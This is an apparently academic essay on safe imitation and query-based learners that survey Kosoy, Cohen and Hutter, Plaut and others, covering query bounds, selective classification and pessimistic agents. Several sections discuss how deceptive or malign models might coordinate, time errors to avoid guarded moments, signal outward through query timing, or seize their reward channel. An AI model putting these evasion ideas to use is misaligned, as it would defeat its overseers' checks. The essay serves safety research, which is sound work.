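Suppose ε is 0.01. If models with a total weight of 0.60 predict 0 and models with a total weight of 0.30 predict 1, the learner outputs 0. If the weights are 0.452 and 0.448, it queries.

The deceptive models contribute at most ε to either side, so the honest models alone would have chosen any output that leads by more than ε. But honest models can be mistaken, and under this rule they can outvote the true model. Kosoy had to assume that any learner without deceptive models is safe, which she called plausible but in need of formal justification. The minimum rule does not need this assumption, because the true model can force a query on its own. She also assumed that asking for help never makes a safe situation unsafe.

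The queries come in two stages. The learner queries only if the two sides are within ε of each other or nearly so, which means that each answer refutes about half the remaining weight as long as that weight is much larger than ε. After about log₂(1/ε) queries, the remaining weight is close to ε. Once it is no more than ε, neither side can lead by more than ε, so the learner queries at every disagreement, as it would under a rule of unanimity. Each answer then refutes at least one model, and since every model weighs at least δ, only about ε/δ of them can be left. The total is roughly

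log(1/ε) + ε/δ

In a mild case, the deceptive models have at most 1 per cent of the prior weight and the true model has at least 0.1 per cent. The first stage then takes about 7 queries and the second about 10. A stricter count that includes the constants the formula leaves out gives a maximum of 23 queries across both stages.

The second term can be enormous if deceptive models have shorter descriptions than the true one. With a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit, a deceptive model that is 100 bits shorter starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times the true model's weight. Cohen pointed out that a single model takes only one query to catch, however much weight it has. Christiano replied that there would be about 2¹⁰⁰ such models, because the 100 spare bits could be filled in that many ways without making the model longer than the true one. If the spare bits change nothing, one answer would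 refute all the copies, but they could also encode different moments at which to err, and each version might then need its own query.

| Extra bits in the true model's description | Approximate ε/δ | Time needed at one query a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 17 hours |
| 20 | 1 million | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ years |

Christiano agreed that the sketch settled the number of queries for deterministic demonstrators. For demonstrators who act partly at random, he expected the second term to become (ε/δ)², because a deceptive model could shift its probabilities slightly without making an outright error. The mild case would then need about 100 queries in its second stage. Cohen was less sure that the result would carry over to these demonstrators, since probabilities that shrink towards zero can still have an infinite sum.

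Christiano expected efficient learners to run one hypothesis most of the time, in which case consulting all the serious candidates would take about ε/δ times as much computation per decision. He also asked whether it would be safe for many systems to stop and wait for help at once.

### Is a deceptive model longer or shorter than an honest one?

Cohen thought the ratio was probably small, because his best estimate was that an honest model needs fewer bits than a deceptive one. A deceptive model has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to depart from it. The part that computes the demonstrator's behaviour would be an honest model on its own, and it should be shorter than the whole.

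Christiano answered that a program can produce a component longer than itself. For example, "Find the smallest number that passes this test and print it" is a short instruction, but the number may have a million digits. Similarly, a short program might use reasoning to produce an accurate model of a person that would take far more space to write out directly, and that program might have its own aim. Cohen's argument works only if the reasoning can always be separated from the aim without adding much length. If it can, Christiano added, the simplest model that fits the data is already safe, and nobody needs a model set to guard against deception.

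Demski's essay gives two reasons to expect honest and deceptive models to be close in length. A model that predicts people must already describe goals and planning, so a deceptive model may need no extra length for these. A short piece of inserted code might also be enough to turn any honest model into a deceptive one. But even a very small difference in length could matter. Christiano said that for models a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the honest model were at a disadvantage of 100 bits, or one ten-billionth of the length. An equally small difference in the other direction would make deceptive models negligible, so the resources the approach needs depend on a quantity that nobody knows how to estimate.

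In 2016, Christiano gave a more specific reason why deceptive models might be short. A few simple rules can describe a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might suspect that a learner somewhere is simulating their universe as a possible explanation of its data. They could then broadcast correct predictions to gain its trust, followed by a false one that serves their interests. An honest model must specify where in the world its data come from, which takes many bits. A model of the beings' universe might need fewer bits for this, because the beings would concentrate on places where predictions have great influence.

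Kosoy first replied that if this explained the data so well, people would probably be living in such a simulation anyway. She later withdrew the argument and accepted that aiming at influential moments could make the deceptive model considerably shorter. She suggested a prior that gives every model a large allowance for describing where its data come from, so that the beings would have no advantage in that part of the description. Christiano worried that an attacker would exploit any flaw left in such a prior, but Kosoy thought most flaws would hurt honest and deceptive models alike.

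In their 2025 paper, Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings are an unnecessary step. A model could choose directly from whatever collection of influential worlds the beings would choose from, and leaving the beings out should make the description shorter. Otherwise, they argue, people should also believe that a hidden intelligence is feeding them their experiences. The reply is persuasive if "influential world" has a short direct description. If the shortest way to pick out such worlds is to describe beings who can work out which ones matter, the reply fails for the reason Christiano gave in 2021. Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly correct for the advanced systems people will actually build.

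The essay *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* gives the argument some credence, with many reservations. An idealised learner that weights programs by length does not expect to be running on a computer inside the world it predicts. The essay treats this as a mistake that an attacker might exploit.

### Could deceptive models coordinate?

One query can expose many deceptive models if they all err at the same step. Cohen expected this to happen often, because some moments offer much more influence than others. If the models spread their attempts to gain influence over many steps, they would tire the demonstrator and help deceptive models as a group, but a model that let itself be exposed early would gain nothing.

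Christiano objected that a competent model would avoid a crowded moment if a query was nearly certain then. Suppose there are two billion deceptive models and the operators will answer only a billion queries. Some of the two billion best opportunities must then have at most a one-half chance of a query, and the models would use those.

Cohen replied that the error itself triggers the query, so the learner does not choose in advance which moments to guard. With a low enough α, every moment is guarded, however many attempts came before. A deceptive model could only wait for the operators to lose patience and raise α. The guarantee therefore holds for any timing, but only if the operators keep answering queries. People who cannot answer another billion queries may well raise α or replace the system, so Christiano's limit is still a practical concern.

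Hubinger suggested a different kind of coordination, in which deceptive models imitate the demonstrator until the true model drops out of the top set, then err together. Cohen answered that waiting would not help them because, by Theorem 2, the true model will probably never drop out if α is low enough, and if α is too high, it will be missing from early on.

Deceptive models could help one another without communicating. A commenter called Ofer pointed out that a deceptive model might prefer a guaranteed takeover by another model to a 0.1 per cent chance of its own. Cohen agreed this was possible but expected few models to reason this way, since a world arranged by a model with a different goal would probably be worth little to them.

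Deceptive models can also control when the system asks for help. Demski considered this close to a fatal flaw, because the timing of a query is a signal to the outside world. Cohen replied that a model can send only one signal before its wrong prediction removes it. Choosing one moment out of a million conveys about 20 bits, which he did not think was dangerous. Several models could combine their signals into a longer message, but any other deceptive model could spoil it by triggering a query of its own. He also suggested adding random queries, on average once every million steps. This defence is stronger when ε/δ is smaller, because fewer models can send signals.

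### Gradient descent keeps only one model

Hubinger first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained system as a perfect Bayesian reasoner, when nobody can guarantee what kind of system training will produce. Rohin Shah replied that Bayesian updating in the scheme represents the training process rather than the trained system's reasoning. That process selects among models that may have aims of their own, and it can select the wrong one. Hubinger said he had misunderstood the setup, withdrew the objection and became more enthusiastic about the research.

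Hubinger still thought most of the danger came from the differences between Bayesian updating and gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Gradient descent starts with one setting of a network's parameters and makes many small changes that reduce its errors. It produces a single network, with no ranked list of alternatives. Hubinger compared it to a Bayesian learner that uses only its top-ranked model, so an honest model in second place would offer no protection. He expected developers to keep using such methods even with far more computing power, because these methods would always get more out of that power than an exact Bayesian method could.

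Kosoy argued that any effective learning method must somehow approximate Bayesian updating, and that training several networks from random starting points might yield something like the top-ranked models. Hubinger considered this progress but expected networks from the same training process to behave very similarly, and more so as they grew larger. If there is a one in five chance that a training method makes every network deceptive in the same way, adding more networks cannot reduce the risk below one in five. Vlad Mikulik also worried about shared errors, although he would still feel safer with several networks than with one. Cohen agreed that such networks might err together and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

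Kosoy also suggested training a single predictor on artificial worlds, where mistakes do no harm, and rewarding it for declining to answer when it is unsure. Hubinger replied that a deceptive predictor could behave well until it saw something its trainers could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor today. Kosoy pointed out that a predictor trained only on artificial data would know too little about the real world to recognise such a sign. Hubinger doubted that a system trained this way could compete with others.

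Later studies support Hubinger's expectation that separately trained networks will resemble one another. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger language models slowly reconverge, which is consistent with it. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four models trained in the same way from different random seeds and found strikingly similar large-scale internal structure, though it examined only one of them closely.

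*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) found similarities between separately trained model families on tasks with many acceptable answers, such as naming a random colour. The researchers searched for an opening text that would give an OLMo 2 model, before any fine-tuning, the same distribution of answers as fine-tuned Tulu 3 models. The resulting distribution helped predict how further training would change Tulu 3's answers. Some of the match is unsurprising, since the researchers chose the opening text to fit Tulu 3.

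All three studies measured outputs or internal structure, neither of which directly measures aims. Two networks may favour the same colours because they learned from similar text. A deceptive network would also answer such questions normally until it chose to cause harm, so these similarities cannot show whether all the networks in an ensemble would turn harmful together.

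## How many requests for help a safe learner needs

A learner that queries at nearly every step is of little use, even if its model set contains a correct model. Christiano's example needed up to 999 queries for 1,000 models, and learning theorists had found the same worst case years earlier in problems that involve no deception. They start with N deterministic hypotheses, which each give one answer to every input, and assume realizability, meaning that one of the N is always right.

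### Unanimity and majority voting

Suppose the sales representative never gives a discount above a fixed limit, and her assistant knows only that the limit is a whole number of pounds from 1 to 1,024. That makes 1,024 hypotheses. When a client asks for a discount, the assistant has to predict whether the representative would grant it.

An assistant that acts only when all the surviving hypotheses agree never makes an error, because the true hypothesis is one of them. Each query removes at least one hypothesis, so the assistant makes at most N − 1 queries, here 1,023. It needs all of them if clients ask for £2, then £3, then £4 and so on, and the representative grants each request, because each answer then removes only one hypothesis.

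An assistant that follows the majority never queries. When the majority is wrong, at least half the hypotheses drop out, so the assistant makes at most log₂ N errors, here 10. But this limit holds only if somebody tells the assistant the right answer after each error. In a scheme with a fallback, the assistant gets the right answer only when it queries, so one that never queries could repeat the same error forever. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that random queries can solve this problem, but with a higher limit on errors. If the assistant queries at random on one step in a hundred and learns only from those steps, the limit on its expected errors rises from 10 to 1,000.

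*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turned the unanimous approach into a general standard called KWIK learning. An adversary chooses the true hypothesis from a known class and then chooses every input. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or say "I don't know" and then see the true output, possibly with noise. One inaccurate answer makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must not exceed δ. The number of "I don't know" answers, which act as queries, must also be bounded, ideally by a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that define the class. Because this guarantee covers any sequence of inputs, it still holds when the learner's own actions affect later inputs, as in reinforcement learning.

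A KWIK learner can ask only about the cases that come up. If the assistant could pick which discount to ask about, it could halve the range each time and find the limit in ten questions. Active learning lets the learner choose its own questions, but the essay *Reliable prediction*, which considers both approaches as ways to predict human answers, warns that an active learner may ask strange questions instead of informative ones.

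Unanimity works well when there are far fewer hypotheses than situations. In an example by Li and colleagues, one regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that memorised the outcomes might need 1,024 queries. But there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so a learner that asks only when its remaining hypotheses disagree needs at most 89. Some infinite hypothesis classes need even fewer queries. If the task is to predict how far any place is from an unknown point on a map, three queries are enough, because three circles that are not centred on one line can meet at only one point.

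Randomness greatly increases the number of queries a learner needs. Under the bound in *Knows What It Knows*, a learner needs 738 queries to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. A demonstrator who varies her choices poses the same difficulty, and the cubic query bound of Cohen and colleagues has to cover that too.

### What a few permitted errors save

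In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum worked out the possible trade-offs between making 1,023 queries with no errors and making ten errors with no queries. Their learner may make at most k errors, and it sees the correct answer after every step, even when it has made an error.

If k is 1 and there are 1,024 hypotheses, the learner sets a threshold at the square root of N, which is 32. It follows the majority if fewer than 32 hypotheses dissent and otherwise answers "I don't know". Each such answer removes at least 32 hypotheses, so there can be at most 32 of them. If the majority turns out to be wrong, fewer than 32 hypotheses survive, and the learner requires unanimity from then on. This adds fewer than 32 more "I don't know" answers, so the total is at most 64.

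For k errors, the general limit is (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)). The table below gives this limit for one to four errors with 1,024 hypotheses. The first row shows the N − 1 limit for a unanimous learner, and the last row shows majority voting, which needs no queries.

| Errors allowed | Most "I don't know" answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues point out that this is essentially an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. The number of eggs is one more than the number of errors the learner is allowed. With two eggs and 1,024 floors, the answer is about 45 drops, and a learner that keeps adjusting its threshold can reduce its requests for help from 64 to about 45.

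Allowing a single error can greatly reduce the number of queries, but the formula treats all errors alike. Suppose exactly one of a company's 1,024 products is illegal to export, and the assistant has to learn which. A unanimous assistant may need 1,023 queries. An assistant that always predicts "legal" makes only one error, but that error is an illegal export, which the queries were meant to prevent.

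For a learner that must never err, the limit of N − 1 queries cannot be improved if, for every group of surviving hypotheses, some input makes just one of them disagree with the rest. The export rule and the discount limit both meet this condition. Rules that require several conditions to hold at once are also hard. Li and colleagues note that with n possible conditions, a learner that guesses can learn the rule with at most n + 1 errors, while a KWIK learner may need a number of queries that grows as 2^(n/2). For 40 conditions, that is 41 errors compared with roughly a million queries.

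A learner can do much better if it exploits the structure of a class and some errors are harmless. Suppose an email needs a manager's approval if it mentions any topic on a secret list, drawn from ten possible topics. There are again 1,024 possible rules. One of the algorithms by Sayedi and colleagues would work as follows:

1. If the email mentions a topic already known to be on the list, get approval.
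2. If it mentions only topics known to be off the list, send it.
3. If it mentions exactly one undecided topic and no listed ones, answer "I don't know".
4. If it mentions two or more undecided topics and no listed ones, get approval.

An error can occur only at the last step, when none of the undecided topics was on the list, and it clears at least two topics. Each "I don't know" settles one topic. If the assistant makes M errors, it therefore gives at most 10 − 2M "I don't know" answers, so errors and "I don't know" answers together never exceed ten. In every error, the assistant asks for approval when none is needed, so it never sends an email without an approval it needed. The algorithm also runs quickly because it keeps three lists of topics instead of comparing all 1,024 rules.

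### Abstaining after a fixed training set

In *selective classification*, a system trains on m random labelled examples and then abstains on inputs it is unsure about. Its *coverage* is the share of new inputs that it answers. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the strictest version, called perfect learning, in which the system must be guaranteed never to make an error.

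Answering only when all the hypotheses that fit the training examples agree gives the greatest coverage possible without risking a wrong answer. If a strategy answers an input on which two of these hypotheses disagree, it could be wrong, because either hypothesis could be the truth.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage of a unanimous system is at least

1 − [N × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / m

For 1,024 hypotheses and 95 per cent confidence, this guarantees coverage of 29 per cent after 1,000 examples and 93 per cent after 10,000. For a system that always answers, the corresponding guarantee depends on the logarithm of N, and the error rate after 10,000 examples is at most about 0.1 per cent. Removing those remaining errors may therefore mean abstaining on up to 7 per cent of inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener also constructed a class, similar to the export rule, for which no zero-error strategy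 can do much better.

For infinite classes there may be no coverage. A linear classifier separates two categories with a straight line or, in more dimensions, a flat surface. Imagine two arcs that bulge towards each other, with one category on each. A new point on an arc lies slightly beyond the straight segment between its neighbours in the training data, so some line that fits all the training examples puts it on the wrong side. The unanimous system therefore abstains on every new point, however many examples it has. This arrangement is contrived, but El-Yaniv and Wiener prove useful coverage guarantees for data that fall into a finite number of bell-shaped clusters.

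They also show that a unanimous system does not always have to examine its models one by one. With linear classifiers, the set of models can be infinite, but two quick checks are enough. The system adds the new input to the training data, first with one label and then with the other, and each time checks whether a straight line can still separate the two classes. If a line can do so both times, two valid models disagree about the input and the system abstains.

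All these results assume realizability. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop this assumption and aim only to match the performance of the best hypothesis in the class. Under certain conditions, the share of inputs on which the system must abstain shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. However, the exact strategy is hard to compute, and matching the best hypothesis provides little safety if that hypothesis makes dangerous errors.

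### When one error may be irreparable

The two papers by Plaut and co-authors account for how bad each error is. Their learner tries to maximize its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and it learns only from a mentor's answers. It never observes the chance of avoiding catastrophe at any single step, since in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

They assume what they call *local generalization*, which means that advice for one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one. If the learner uses the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step differs from what the mentor's own action in x would give by at most

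L × distance(x, x′)

where L is a fixed number. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot. If L is 0.02 per millimetre, reusing the decision adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails for a description based on size alone, and a better description would have to place the two spots far apart.

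In 2024 Plaut and colleagues proved that local generalization is not enough to guarantee safety with few queries. Their example is a line of situations divided into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and a query in one section gives no information about the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and an L of 1, the wrong action never has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at any step. But a learner that makes only 1,000 queries has to guess in at least nine sections out of ten. If it guesses wrongly half the time, its chance of surviving all million steps is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have survived. They also proved more generally that if the query rate falls to zero, the worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches certainty, even for a learner that knows all the situations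 in advance.

The proof depends on mentors whose behaviour can follow any pattern across the sections. The positive results rule out such mentors by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple in one of two senses. The class may have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which limits the errors that the best learner makes if it sees every answer. Or it may have a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every combination of answers. In that case the situations must also be *smooth*, meaning they cannot concentrate too heavily in one small region. For example, the class of policies that grant discounts up to a fixed limit has a VC dimension of only 1, even if the limit can be any real number. Without smoothness, though, an adversary could always choose a request between the highest discount granted so far and the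 lowest one refused, and so force errors forever.

The learner in the 2025 paper works as follows when there are two actions, a planned number of steps T and situations described by n numerical features:

1. Replace the class of policies with a finite selection that approximates it, and give each policy the same weight.
2. At each step, propose an action at random, in proportion to the total weight of the policies that recommend it.
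3. Search the earlier situations that prompted a query for being unfamiliar, and find the nearest one in which the mentor took the proposed action. If it is further away than a threshold ε, or there is none, query and do what the mentor does.
4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
5. On a small random share of steps, query the mentor anyway and reduce the weight of each policy that gave the wrong answer by about 63 per cent.

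Random queries keep the number of errors low, and the familiarity check limits the risk each error adds. With one feature, the number of errors may grow roughly as T^(1/4), but the designers set ε to T^(−1/2), so the added risk per error falls faster than the number of errors rises. The total added risk, compared with the mentor's, is at most about T^(−1/4), ignoring L, a logarithm and factors that depend on the class. This total approaches zero for learners designed to run longer because they start with a stricter threshold, but a particular learner does not necessarily become less dangerous with every step it takes.

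The query rate also approaches zero, but very slowly when there are many features. A learner has to gather advice throughout the space of situations, and the number of small regions in that space grows exponentially with the number of features. In the 2025 paper, the number of queries is at most a multiple of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). As a rough illustration, setting that multiple to 1 gives a query rate of at most T^(-1/(2n+2)).

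| Features | Share of steps with a query, for T of one million | T needed for a share of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The 2024 algorithm had a weaker limit, which for one feature gives a T of 10¹² in the last column. These are worst-case upper limits, and a real learner might need far fewer queries. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as only barely better than constant querying when n is large. They suggest that starting the learner with recorded mentor decisions could improve these bounds considerably.

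### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A learner could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so the 2024 paper left open whether a learner could also earn high reward when some actions are irreversible. The 2025 paper shows that the same algorithm can do both.

The learner never observes its payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The guarantee therefore covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including definitions based on which states the learner moves into. This means the learner visits states with nearly the same probabilities as the mentor would. Since it also acts almost as the mentor would in those states, its total reward is close to the mentor's. The shortfall over T steps is at most T + 1 times the added risk of catastrophe, so for one feature the average shortfall per step falls roughly as T^(−1/4).

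This learner can't deliberately improve on its mentor because it doesn't see rewards. Plaut and colleagues contrast it with a Bayesian method that Kosoy published in 2019, which can eventually earn the best possible reward. Kosoy's method requires a mentor that takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. It also requires a finite number of states and hypotheses, whereas the 2025 result allows infinitely many of both.

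### Familiarity in place of a prior

Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian inference because calculating a posterior is usually infeasible in a complex world. They replaced the prior with a known class of policies and a measure of distance. The policies start with equal weights, so nobody has to estimate how probable the true one is or choose an α well below its weight. The method still assumes realizability, meaning that the mentor's policy must belong to the class.

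The algorithm keeps a weighted set of policies, but disagreement among them does not trigger queries. If half the weight favours granting a discount and half favours refusing it, the learner picks one option at random and acts on it if it has seen the mentor do the same in a similar case. It queries the mentor when the situation is unfamiliar, even if all the policies agree. The set is optional, since the proof works with any default learner that makes few errors when it sees the mentor's answers only at random steps.

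A familiarity check based on distance can catch errors that a model set misses. In the earlier example of the sarcastic client, every model predicted that the representative would double the order. The check would have prompted a query if the description of emails placed sarcastic ones far from sincere ones. If the description placed them close together, local generalization would fail, and the learner would double the order without asking for help, as it would with the model set.

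The check also restricts deceptive policies. The learner acts alone only if the mentor has taken the same action in a situation no more than ε away, so a single harmful proposal adds at most L × ε to the risk, whichever policy makes it. But if a policy proposed a harmful action at every step, the limit on total added risk with one feature could reach L × √T, which is no protection over a long run. The learner still needs random queries to expose such a policy and reduce its weight.

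All of this depends on measuring distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. They add that finding the finite selection of policies takes a lot of computation and that their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a learner pays for expert answers and may correct them before using them. Its guarantee limits the total loss from poor decisions about when to ask and from errors made while learning the corrections. The guarantee does not cover irreversible harm, so a learner could meet it and still make one disastrous error.

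*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) returns to reward-seeking learners with one or more mentors. Its agent almost always maximizes expected value, and the frequency of mentor interventions falls towards zero. The mentors need to know one safe action but need not recognise every catastrophic one. The method makes the agent cautious by scaling its rewards, which the paper presents as simpler than judging each plan by its worst case over a set of world models.

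## Planning for the worst case over a set of world models

The learner described by Plaut and colleagues never sees its rewards, so it cannot deliberately do better than its mentor. An agent that sees its rewards can search for better actions, but the search may lead it into situations where nobody has shown it what is safe. In 2020 Cohen and Hutter proposed that such an agent plan for the worst case among the most probable models of its environment. This idea was later reused in the imitator that uses the minimum rule.

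Earlier methods for worst-case planning assumed the agent already knew roughly how likely each action was to lead to each outcome. Cohen and Hutter object that an agent could know this only after observing every failure it was supposed to avoid. Their agent starts with only a prior over world models.

### The pessimistic agent

A world model takes the history so far and the next action, and gives probabilities for the agent's next observation and reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy in a model is the total reward the model predicts for it, scaled to the same range. Later rewards count for less because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, such as 0.99, for every step into the future.

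At each step the agent fills its top set with the most probable world models until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share β (beta). It then follows the policy that achieves

max over policies π of [ min over models ν in the top set of V(π, ν) ]

where V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in model ν. In other words, it finds the worst value that any top model predicts for each policy, and chooses the policy whose worst value is highest.

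Suppose the sales representative's assistant now earns reward from sales and can offer a client either the usual contract or a new kind. It has two world models. Model A, with a weight of 0.9, predicts that the client will like the new contract, which makes it worth 0.9. Model B, with a weight of 0.1, predicts that the client will leave for good, which makes the new contract worth 0. The usual contract is worth 0.6 under both models.

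| β | Models in the top set | Worst value of the new contract | Worst value of the usual contract | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | A and B | 0 | 0.6 | Usual |
| 0.8 | A | 0.9 | 0.6 | New |

An agent that averaged the two models by weight would value the new contract at 0.81 and offer it. The pessimistic agent refuses to offer it at any β of 0.9 or more, because model A alone then does not exceed the required share. This agent becomes more cautious as β rises, unlike the imitator, which becomes more cautious as its α falls.

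### When the agent queries its mentor

The agent leaves exploration to its mentor. To decide whether to query her, it takes these steps:

1. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their posterior weights.
2. Calculate X, the value of acting as that mentor would in that world.
3. Calculate Y, the worst-case value of the agent's own best policy.
4. Draw a random positive number Z, for example from between 0 and 2.
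5. Query if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero.

In the example with a β of 0.95, Y is 0.6. Suppose the agent is certain that the mentor would offer the new contract. Nine times out of ten, it draws model A. X is then 0.9, and the agent queries if Z is below 0.3, which has a probability of 0.15. If it draws model B, X is 0 and it does not query. The overall query probability is therefore 0.135. If the mentor offers the new contract and the client stays, that refutes model B, and the agent will offer the contract itself next time.

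If the agent is instead certain that the mentor would offer the usual contract, X and Y are both 0.6, so the agent never queries and offers the usual contract forever, although it considers the new one 90 per cent likely to be better. The two models disagree completely about the new contract in both cases, so disagreement alone does not trigger a query. The agent queries only when the mentor might earn more than the agent can count on earning alone.

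### Matching the mentor in the limit

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy is in the limit at least as high as the value of the mentor's, and the probability of querying the mentor tends to zero. Both results assume realizability, meaning that the set of world models contains the true environment and the set of mentor models contains the true mentor. Neither set has to be finite, and a world model may depend on the entire history.

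Every world model either loses its weight or ends up correctly predicting what happens under the agent's actual behaviour. The models in the top set therefore all eventually agree with the truth, but only about actions that somebody takes. The proof extends this to the mentor's policy by contradiction. If that policy remained better than the agent's by some fixed margin at infinitely many steps, the query probability at those steps would stay above some positive level, and so would the chance that the mentor acts for k steps in a row. Such runs would occur infinitely often, so the top models would learn what the mentor's policy achieves over k steps. If the advantage came from those steps, the agent would already have adopted it, so it would have to come later. But k can be arbitrarily large, and discounting makes rewards in the distant future almost worthless, which contradicts the fixed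 margin.

A limit result does not constrain what the agent does at any particular timestep. An agent that earned almost nothing for its first billion steps and then matched the mentor would satisfy it, and so would one that queried at every step for that long. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but know of none for agents' performance in environments this general.

The comparison also starts from the agent's current position, so an assistant that had already driven away every client would still match a mentor starting from the same position. Proving that the agent is safe therefore requires a separate theorem.

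### Avoiding events that have never happened

The theorem covers any event that has not happened yet. With a high enough β, the agent will probably never be the first to cause the event, though the mentor may be. This holds over the agent's whole lifetime, including its first step. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it.

Suppose the assistant has never sent the company's price list to a competitor. The set contains the true world model and a false copy that makes the same predictions until the assistant sends the list, then predicts zero reward forever. While the list stays private, the copy keeps its weight relative to the true model. A deceptive model would keep its weight in the same way, but this false model protects the company. As long as the copy is in the top set, sending the list has a worst-case value of zero. The assistant will prefer any action with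 a positive worst-case value, and if it has none, it queries.

Let w_E be the prior weight of this false copy. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause the event is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w_E

The copy has to be in the model set, so Cohen and Hutter assume that the set contains every world model a computer could run within some limit on time and memory, and that checking for the event fits within that limit. They also assume that true rewards never fall to zero. This assumption ensures that a worst-case value of zero eventually stops forcing the agent to query, but the proof of the safety theorem does not use it.

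The required β can be very close to 1. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit and the event takes 20 bits to describe, the copy has about a millionth of the true model's weight. Letting the mentor make the first N decisions, the remedy suggested for the imitator, would help only to a limited extent. Even if the true model then held nearly all the weight, β would have to be about 0.99999999 to reduce the chance of failure to 1 per cent.

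Cohen and Hutter's informal case for the agent's usefulness assumes a much lower β. They ask how often people fail to exploit patterns that they could be 99 per cent certain of from their own observations, and hesitantly answer "very often". An agent with a β of 0.99 could exploit those patterns and outperform a human mentor. But at that β, the safety bound is informative only if the copy has more than 1 per cent of the prior weight, so the event must take fewer than about seven bits to describe. Cohen and Hutter do not show that an agent cautious enough for the theorem would still outperform people.

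The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events. An assistant that will never be the first to leak a price list will also never be the first to win a client in Japan, if the two events are equally easy to describe. When a new event is unavoidable, such as the thousandth email, every action has a worst-case value of zero, so the mentor handles that email. The reward that follows refutes the false copy.

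Cohen and Hutter also show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. The agent may still take the mentor's actions at different frequencies. In their example, a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 0.5. For any β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. An observer testing for a slight bias towards heads will eventually become 99 per cent sure of it, which would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice.

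The observer's certainty is an unprecedented event, so if β is high enough, the agent will probably not be the one to cause it. Since it happens anyway, the mentor probably causes it with her own flip, after the agent's choices have brought the count close to the threshold. Designers who rely on the safety theorem therefore have to trust the mentor in every situation the agent might lead her into, including ones she would hardly ever have reached alone.

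Cohen and Hutter also hope that pessimism will discourage *wireheading*, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. Suppose operators reward the agent by typing a number on a keyboard. In one model, reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and in another, it depends only on the number typed. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its top set would not, because a takeover would bring little reward if the first model is true. Cohen and Hutter present this as a motivation for their approach and do not claim to have proved it.

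The agent can run only in very simple worlds. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that plans to within a chosen error by examining every sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a certain length. With a γ of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, that length is 459 steps. With only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are more than 10⁴¹⁴ such sequences.

### Learning the best policy in a world with traps

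Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, does give bounds for a finite period, but under stronger assumptions. She studies worlds that contain *traps*, states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can earn. She measures an agent by its *regret*, the gap between its expected reward and that of the best possible policy. This comparison starts at the beginning, so the reward lost to a trap counts as regret even if the agent does its best afterwards.

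| | Cohen and Hutter | Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| World models | Possibly infinitely many, each of which may depend on the whole history | A finite number, each with finitely many states |
| Mentor | Any policy in the set of mentor models | Never enters a trap, and takes a best action with probability above ε in every state |
| Performance | At least the mentor's, in the limit | Close to the best possible, with a bound for each planning horizon |
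| Queries | Probability tends to zero | Number grows roughly as the fourth root of the horizon |

The planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps. Each of Kosoy's N hypotheses describes both how the world works and how the mentor behaves, and the agent knows in advance how much reward each state gives. The algorithm works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, draw one hypothesis at random in proportion to its weight, and plan to follow the policy that is best if it is true.
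2. Before each action, check every remaining hypothesis. If any of them gives the mentor no chance of taking that action, query.
3. Otherwise, take the action.
4. After each step, update the weights and discard any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold.
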